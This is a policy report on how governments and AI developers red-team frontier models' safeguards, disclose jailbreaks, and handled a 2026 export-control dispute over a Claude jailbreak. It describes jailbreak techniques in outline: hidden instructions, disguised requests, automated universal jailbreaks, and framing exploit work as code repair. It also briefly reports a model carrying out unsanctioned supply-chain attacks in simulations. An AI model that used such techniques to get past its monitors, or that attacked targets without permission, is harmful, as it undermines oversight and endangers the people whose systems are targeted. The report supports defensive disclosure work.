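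Some of the engineering changes addressed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. More training would probably not have helped, because a monitor can't block material it never receives. UK AISI found these flaws by attacking the whole product instead of the model alone.

Working by hand and with automated tools, the testers also found a set of universal jailbreaks that got past the monitors. OpenAI strengthened the monitors and used the same set to measure its progress. A monitor can get better at catching familiar jailbreaks without getting better at catching new ones, so the later rounds of attack were a more demanding test than the set.

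According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while developing it. A real attacker who set off that many warnings would probably lose their account before finishing. OpenAI is unlikely to have misreported UK AISI's view, since UK AISI published its own post about the collaboration a day later. But OpenAI did not say how many universal jailbreaks still worked in August, or how long the last ones took to find.

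The warnings mainly protect against people who develop a jailbreak from scratch. Someone who starts with a finished one needs fewer attempts and would probably set off fewer warnings. With bans turned off, UK AISI could finish jailbreaks that other people would have been banned for trying to develop. If a government kept one of these, its spies could use it without repeating the development attempts likely to set off warnings, and so could a criminal who stole it.

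### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's work with US CAISI and UK AISI began as consultations and grew over about a year into repeated testing, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two bodies attacked several early versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. They tested the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment.

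The testers got past the filters using hidden instructions, disguised requests and jailbreaks designed around the blind spots of particular filters. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched the flaws the hidden instructions had exploited, improved its detection of disguised text and adjusted the filters to cover the blind spots. In September 2025 it was still using the automated system's jailbreak to improve its safeguards, so its fix for that jailbreak was apparently unfinished.

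Another universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem by disguising harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of flaw, because if it had only taught the filters to recognise that disguise, an attacker could have invented another.

Suppose a school's filter blocks English requests for essays, and a pupil asks in French. If the school adds French to the filter, the pupil could try Welsh. The school could instead check the chatbot's finished answers for essays, whatever language the pupil asked in. That takes more work, but the school would not have to keep adding languages to the filter.

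If the government testers had kept this jailbreak secret, Anthropic might have continued patching individual disguises while anyone else who found the weakness in the design could still exploit it. An intelligence agency would also have more reason to withhold a jailbreak like this than a simpler one, because routine patches for other flaws would be less likely to block it by accident.

Anthropic did not say how many flaws the testers found, which government found each one, or how long the repairs took. It kept giving the testers newer versions, so they could check its repairs, but it published no results from such checks. NIST's brief confirmation did not include any of this information either.

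### What the developers gave the testers

Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models at every level of protection, from unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop a jailbreak against a weakly protected version and then refine it against better protected ones. The unprotected, or "helpful-only", versions also gave them a baseline for judging how much dangerous help a jailbreak had unlocked.

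The company also gave the testers details of how its safeguards worked, its records of known flaws, and its exact rules on forbidden content, including specific prohibited requests. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, which show how strongly a classifier flags a piece of text, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close to succeeding. At the busiest times, the company and the testers were in contact every day.

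So the governments and developers exchange sensitive information. The governments report flaws, and the developers provide much of what the governments would need to find more.

Government testing of misuse safeguards had become fairly routine by 2026. For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI gave both CAISI and UK AISI a version that refused fewer hacking requests. For GPT-5.6, released that summer, it gave UK AISI the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI said in a July 2026 post that it also red-teams the monitors that frontier developers use internally.

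A government that decided to keep flaws secret would already have all of this access. Even with a helpful-only model, it might want a jailbreak so that it could use the public product without the developer knowing who was asking. The classifier scores and safeguard designs would give it a real advantage in finding one.

But the advantage would fade. Testers generally seem to use these models through the developer's systems, so the developer could probably cut off access. It could not take back documents or what the testers had learned, but both go out of date. Anthropic's restructuring must have made some older design details obsolete, and a list of known flaws loses much of its usefulness once the developer has fixed them. To stay current, a government would have to keep testing new models, and so keep the developer's trust while hiding some of what it found.

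There is no public evidence that either government has used this material for anything except testing and improving safeguards. Developers could reduce the risk by sharing less, but the testers would then find fewer flaws. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI's access had helped uncover some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

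In December 2025, UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the time UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that protection varied between companies.

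The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said this work meant collaborating directly with developers to find flaws and "fix them before they are widely used". The statement clearly favours disclosure, but it isn't a rule and wasn't about war.

Hours of expert work are a reasonable measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak, but the figure depends heavily on the subject. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies said this was because companies had invested in protecting a small part of what their models can do. A model can therefore look very secure in its developer's launch documents even if people online can get it to produce abusive content the same day.

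Defenders seemed to be gaining ground at the start of 2026. CNAS reported that in January red-teamers had failed to find a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's approach after 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. A month later, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CNAS, the technique works without access to a model's internal parameters and began a period when jailbreaks were easier to find.

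### Jailbreaks of the 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with the model on April 23, describes a universal jailbreak that UK AISI developed in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave UK AISI kept the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

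UK AISI therefore did not confirm the fix before release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reported the institute's findings, gives the same account. OpenAI wrote that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate outside red-teaming campaigns, but that doesn't show that it blocked UK AISI's.

UK AISI also jailbroke Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June 2026, days before a jailbreak report from outside researchers led to the export-control order. CNAS, citing Anthropic's document on the model, reported that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. CNAS did not mention a fix or a retest, so it is unclear from its account whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak before release.

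OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding security holes and developing ways to exploit them. They also didn't seem to make the model less capable, which some jailbreaks do.

For hacking, OpenAI is more worried about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each step would have to put in rapidly increasing effort and would get worse results.

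By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. It did not say that UK AISI had confirmed the fixes. UK AISI expected more red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks, which was reasonable because it had found new ones in every round.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of how it fixed a jailbreak that it had found itself. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. OpenAI carried out both the attack and the retest. Neither company has published before-and-after figures like these for a jailbreak found by UK AISI.

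That jailbreak came from an automated search that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks of its own within hours. This shows that a separate team of attackers can be valuable even to a company that spends heavily on attacking its own models.

The short times don't show that safeguards got worse after the Trends Report. The 2026 findings mostly concerned hacking. The testers also had better tools and could watch how the safeguards reacted to each attempt, so an outsider would probably need longer.

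Less public information is available about government safeguard tests of newer models. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. This statement does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and it is the company's judgement rather than a government's confirmation of a fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of the time on a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. On severe biological requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. The comparison favors the new model because OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. OpenAI also tested the model without the monitors that would normally back it up.

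Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting security holes, and the company said it had taken measures against them. It also retried older jailbreaks for hacking help, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. OpenAI did not say whether these older jailbreaks included UK AISI's.

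OpenAI did not list UK AISI among the groups that tested GPT-6 Astra's misuse safeguards, although the institute had the model before release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would attack targets without permission. The testers turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, so these tests don't show how hard the classifiers are to get past. There was therefore no publicly reported UK AISI jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra whose fix anyone could confirm.

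*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model had gone through standard testing with the government and that the government had not asked for changes. The government may still have found flaws, since testers can report a jailbreak without asking for changes.

UK AISI's latest published tests cover GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers again disabled the hacking safeguards to see whether the models could break into a well-protected company network. The results therefore include no jailbreak, and there was no fix for AISI to confirm.

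### Advice on disclosing jailbreaks

On September 2, 2025, ten days before the companies described their 2025 tests, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for developers on handling reports of "safeguard bypasses", such as jailbreaks. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far methods for reporting ordinary software flaws could work for AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the advice drew on the NCSC's research and on UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a Gray Swan competition.

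The two bodies broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report jailbreaks, including new programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic that pay for reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarised their main recommendations. Developers should define clearly what they want people to look for, and should review their own safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before opening a programme. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique number for each.

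Most of this advice is sensible and routine. A developer that can't reproduce a reported flaw can't easily tell whether its fix has worked. According to the advice, sorting through reports could also take a lot of staff time, and having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

The two bodies left some of the harder problems as questions for research, including how to judge the severity of a jailbreak without knowing where people will use the model, how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models, and how public the programmes should be. Anthropic later published an early draft of a severity scale when it made Fable 5 available again.

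The advice was aimed at developers that receive reports from outsiders. As summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, it did not cover what a government body should do with a jailbreak its own staff had found. Support for disclosure from the NCSC, a part of GCHQ, is notable, but encouraging companies to accept reports does not commit the NCSC to sending them.

A year later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that outside researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. UK AISI, by contrast, had been meeting OpenAI's engineers about once a week. If a government stopped reporting jailbreaks, independent researchers would be a poor substitute, because they have less access to the safeguards and more trouble reaching the people who repair them.

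### When UK AISI publishes its findings

UK AISI usually tells the developer first and the public later. It began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, but its post about working with OpenAI and Anthropic appeared on September 13, a month after GPT-5's release. Judging by its list of posts, the institute published its GPT-5.5 evaluation between April 28 and May 5, 2026, within two weeks of that model's release. The GPT-6 Astra simulations appeared 25 days after that model's release, on September 28.

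These dates don't suggest a fixed timetable. Waiting to publish is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, and it isn't retention, because the developer already knows about the flaw.

Sometimes the developer publishes the finding instead. The companies reported the jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in their own documents, and UK AISI's list of posts has no separate entry on the misuse safeguards of either model. This gives developers some control over how the public learns of their models' flaws. But OpenAI included UK AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow, which is unflattering and may mean the institute had some say in the wording.

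Public silence is therefore weak evidence of whether a government has told the developer about a jailbreak. For weeks or months, outsiders would be unable to tell a jailbreak that UK AISI had reported from one it had kept secret.

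## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US cabinet learned of a jailbreak of Anthropic's newest model two days after the model's release. In response, the government issued an order that took two models offline worldwide. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak, and neither government testing body appears to have known of it before they did. The episode shows how senior American officials handled a flaw that the developer told them was minor.

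### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations that use its Mythos models to find and repair software weaknesses.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's researchers found a way past the model's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the flaw, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern.

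Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cited a person who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials. CNAS wrote that researchers at several of these companies had jailbroken the model too, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

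On Friday, June 12, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei pointed out that the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

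Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped create Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for rewarding people who report flaws. Anthropic gave her a copy of the research paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used code with known security holes and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to look for the holes when asked directly, but helped when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

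Moussouris concluded that this was legitimate defensive work and not a real bypass. Anthropic mostly agreed. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes.

But Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its June 12 statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That seems too mild, because the company's own list of what Fable 5's filters should stop includes writing exploits. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the safeguard failed, but an attacker gained little that was new.

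Moussouris is an expert but not a neutral reviewer, since Anthropic made the selection. Willison (2026) quoted an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying for the review. Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, although the administration reportedly saw Anthropic's choice as partisan. The review describes the paper's contents and reports no new tests of the models.

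*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that other models could do similar work. Their signatures add little evidence on the technical question because, according to Moussouris, colleagues who signed had not read the paper.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. He wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks said he believed this based on conversations with people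 inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It also wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore knew about the technique, but by its own account it lacked written evidence from the government and confirmation that officials were not worried about something else.

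Both sides agree that Amodei argued the jailbreak was minor and that Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company first said it would do nothing because the problem wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve the issue. Both could be honest descriptions of the same calls if officials took an argument about severity as a refusal.

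Anthropic could not realistically make a repair within the 90-minute deadline because it had to train a new filter, which it announced 18 days after the order. Withdrawal was the only part of the demand it could have met that afternoon. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours urging the company to act and that the controls were "a last resort," as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

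The government's best argument was that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was unusually powerful. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none matched Mythos. On this view, even a small gap in the safeguards was alarming, since a wider one would give the public a very capable hacking tool. However, neither Anthropic nor Moussouris found that Amazon's technique unlocked abilities unique to Mythos, and the government has not published evidence that it did.

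The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These other possible reasons make the episode weaker evidence of how the government normally responds to a jailbreak.

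### CAISI's part

Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI did find a jailbreak, which Anthropic evidently did not count as universal. The company also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release, but another source close to Anthropic said only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

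CAISI's actions between Amazon's warning and the order are harder to establish. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof". The official did not mention CAISI. In their June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick which agencies or outside evaluators had taken part in the technical assessment. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the government's concern and a chance to remedy the problem.

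Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. This suggests that CAISI's work informed the decision, but Kessler did not say that CAISI had reproduced the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say who ran them or when.

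CAISI's role after the order is clearer. Its researchers tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the shutdown.

### The legal basis of the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

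Lutnick cited a rule on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, along with a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the rule applies only to certain countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 made possible.

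It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as receiving an export. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 see only its answers, not its code or its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers. The Harvard essay called that a stretch, because the rules do not treat finished software as this kind of export merely because someone could, with enough effort, work out its source code.

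Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

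Kessler told Congress that these letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials could therefore shut down a model over a flaw without other departments' agreement and without describing the flaw to the developer in writing.

### What ended the dispute

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Tom Brown, a company co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

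Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before the heavily protected one and was available to partners the government had approved. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had weighed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This sequence makes sense if the government cared mainly about who could use the model. It also gave defenders their tool back sooner.

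For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

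Officials reportedly at first demanded safeguards that nobody could get past. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible with current methods. The government settled for a targeted fix and promises about future models.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models, and their safeguards, when the models significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Its staff would work alongside government testers, and it would set aside computing power for their research. If it found a significant jailbreak, it would investigate quickly, notify officials and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them.

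These promises cover what the company will tell the government. Anthropic announced no matching promise from the government to give it written evidence of a flaw, or to do so before acting. The commitments are voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2.

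### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute had lasted partly because there was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Scores on four criteria place a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

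| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same thing | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single security hole | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
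| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exposes one exceptionally dangerous security hole or if no repair is likely soon. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0.

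Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would now be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also score CJS-0 or close to it. Officials who believed that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have scored it much higher. With the scale, both sides would at least have seen which measurement they disagreed about, and testers could then have run the same task on several models.

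The scale would not have settled whose measurement counted. Anthropic would use it to decide how fast to respond to jailbreaks of its own models, and has a commercial interest in low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this problem about developers in general, because companies often grade reports against rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and a serious jailbreak is bad for their reputation.

Governments would also need to apply the discoverability criterion carefully. A jailbreak known only to an intelligence agency might score low because few people could obtain it. An official who wanted to keep it secret could cite that score as evidence that the public was safe, even though a criminal could find the same technique at any time.

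### What the government did with the flaw

No public evidence suggests that the government tried to keep Amazon's jailbreak for its own use. Officials raised it with Anthropic the day after Jassy's call and wanted it fixed. By Anthropic's account, though, they acted on evidence that they had not fully shared. This did less harm than it might have because Amazon had warned Anthropic directly, so Anthropic could still study the technique. If the warning had reached only the NSA, Anthropic would have had to look for the flaw from a spoken description.

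The case is weak evidence of whether officials would keep a more valuable flaw secret. Amazon had already told Anthropic about this one, so officials could not have kept it from the company. The technique was also of very little use to an intelligence agency if, as Anthropic found, several public models could do the same work. A much better test of the government's intentions would be a flaw that only the government knew about and that gave access to an adversary's systems.

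The episode may also have changed what companies are willing to report. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". A researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak now has to consider that telling officials could lead to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a product. Developers also have a reason to keep their own findings quiet, although Anthropic has promised to share its findings.

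### Two proposals for handling the next jailbreak

CNAS published its proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the proposal, CAISI and the NSA would meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. Their staff would receive a report, reproduce the attack and variations on it, try it on other companies' models, and judge its severity. They would then coordinate information-sharing within the government and decide when it was safe to publish.

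The government would match its response to the risk. It might ask the developer to issue a simple patch in a mild case, or to restrict the model to users with verified identities in a more serious one. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if a jailbreak proved hard to fix.

This process would have helped in June. Testing Amazon's technique on other models would have checked Anthropic's main argument before anyone issued an order, and could plausibly have been done in days. But the process would be only advisory, so Lutnick could still have sent the letter on Friday evening, and officials who believed an attack was imminent might not have waited for the results.

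A greater weakness is that CNAS does not list telling the developer as a separate step with a deadline. Developers would presumably learn of a jailbreak when officials asked for a patch. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to include it, but because it would help receive and reproduce reports, it would routinely see working jailbreaks before developers had fixed them. The arrangement would be safer if CAISI had to send each confirmed report to the developer within a few days and the NSA could not suspend that rule by itself.

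Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse instead. It would accept reports from outside researchers all year, grade them on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on the number of jailbreaks reported and how long they took to fix.

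Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of ordinary software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. Anthropic has also opened a reporting programme, but only for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers aren't paid for their reports, but they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

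Simultaneous notice would address Anthropic's complaint, because the company and the government would have the same document. It would also help when one technique works on several companies' models, as Amazon's apparently did. Each company would hear about it, whereas the June order singled out one developer.

The proposed clearinghouse would have limited independence. Developers would pay for the rewards, which could give them influence over the organisation that grades them. Participation would be voluntary unless a law required it. Government bodies would receive each jailbreak while developers were still fixing it, so an agency could briefly use it against someone else. The clearinghouse could pass on only what people sent it, and an intelligence agency that found a jailbreak itself would not have to submit it.

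## Executive Order 14409 and classified testing under the NSA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline. Order 14409 gave the NSA the central role in a new classified programme for testing how well AI models can hack. It does not name CAISI, which until then had handled most of the government's testing of frontier models. Because the NSA spies on foreign computers, it has more reason than CAISI to keep some flaws secret.

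### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave three officials 60 days to set up the programme: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA).

Executive Order 14409 required a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests whose contents are secret, to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required a decision on how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define. The order leaves the determination to the NSA director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA, and Defense Department officials.

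The order's wording doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, assumed that the NSA rules on each model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quoted his complaint that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest. Koopman wrote that companies can decline the program but not the label. But the order attaches no duties to the label, so its effect depends on what other officials do with it.

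The rest of the programme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That period may end well before the public release.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony. David Sacks called the 30-day period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is probably enough to find flaws, since UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. It may not be enough to repair them and test the repairs, which took UK AISI and OpenAI about three months for OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025.

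The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these would protect a company against leaks and theft. The requirements on use could matter more for how flaws are handled, because a term that allowed access only for testing would bar the NSA from searching an unreleased model for weaknesses to exploit. The order does not specify the terms, and the government has not published any.

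Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and the Commerce Department used export-control law later the same month to require a licence for two Anthropic models.

### Sharing results "as appropriate"

Only one phrase in Section 3 covers disclosure to developers, and it directs officials to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for sharing, no minimum level of detail and no test for what is appropriate.

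It is also unclear who decides whether to share results with a company. The sentence makes the three departments that build the benchmark responsible for sharing, but Senator Budd's office read the order as leaving the decision to the NSA director. If that reading is right, the director both sets the threshold and decides whether a company learns how its model did.

A developer that asks for a ruling would presumably hear whether its model is covered, but it might not hear which tasks the model completed. A jailbreak that testers found during their work may not count as an "assessment." The developer could not sue for the results, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

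NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a small role. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The order does not require the NSA director to consult NIST when making the determination.

None of this shows that the NSA has withheld anything. The agency has a practical reason to share results, since a developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous may release it too widely. But officials have discretion over whether to share them, and nobody outside the process can check how they decide.

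### Three kinds of testing that are easy to confuse

News reports about government AI testing often use "vulnerabilities" to mean several different things. Suppose the NSA receives a new model that is good at programming.

Its testers could give the model a practice network and see whether it can break in. This test would measure the model's abilities, which is also the purpose of the benchmark in section 3, and produce a score or a description. A high score is not a flaw, because the developer may have wanted a model that understands security very well.

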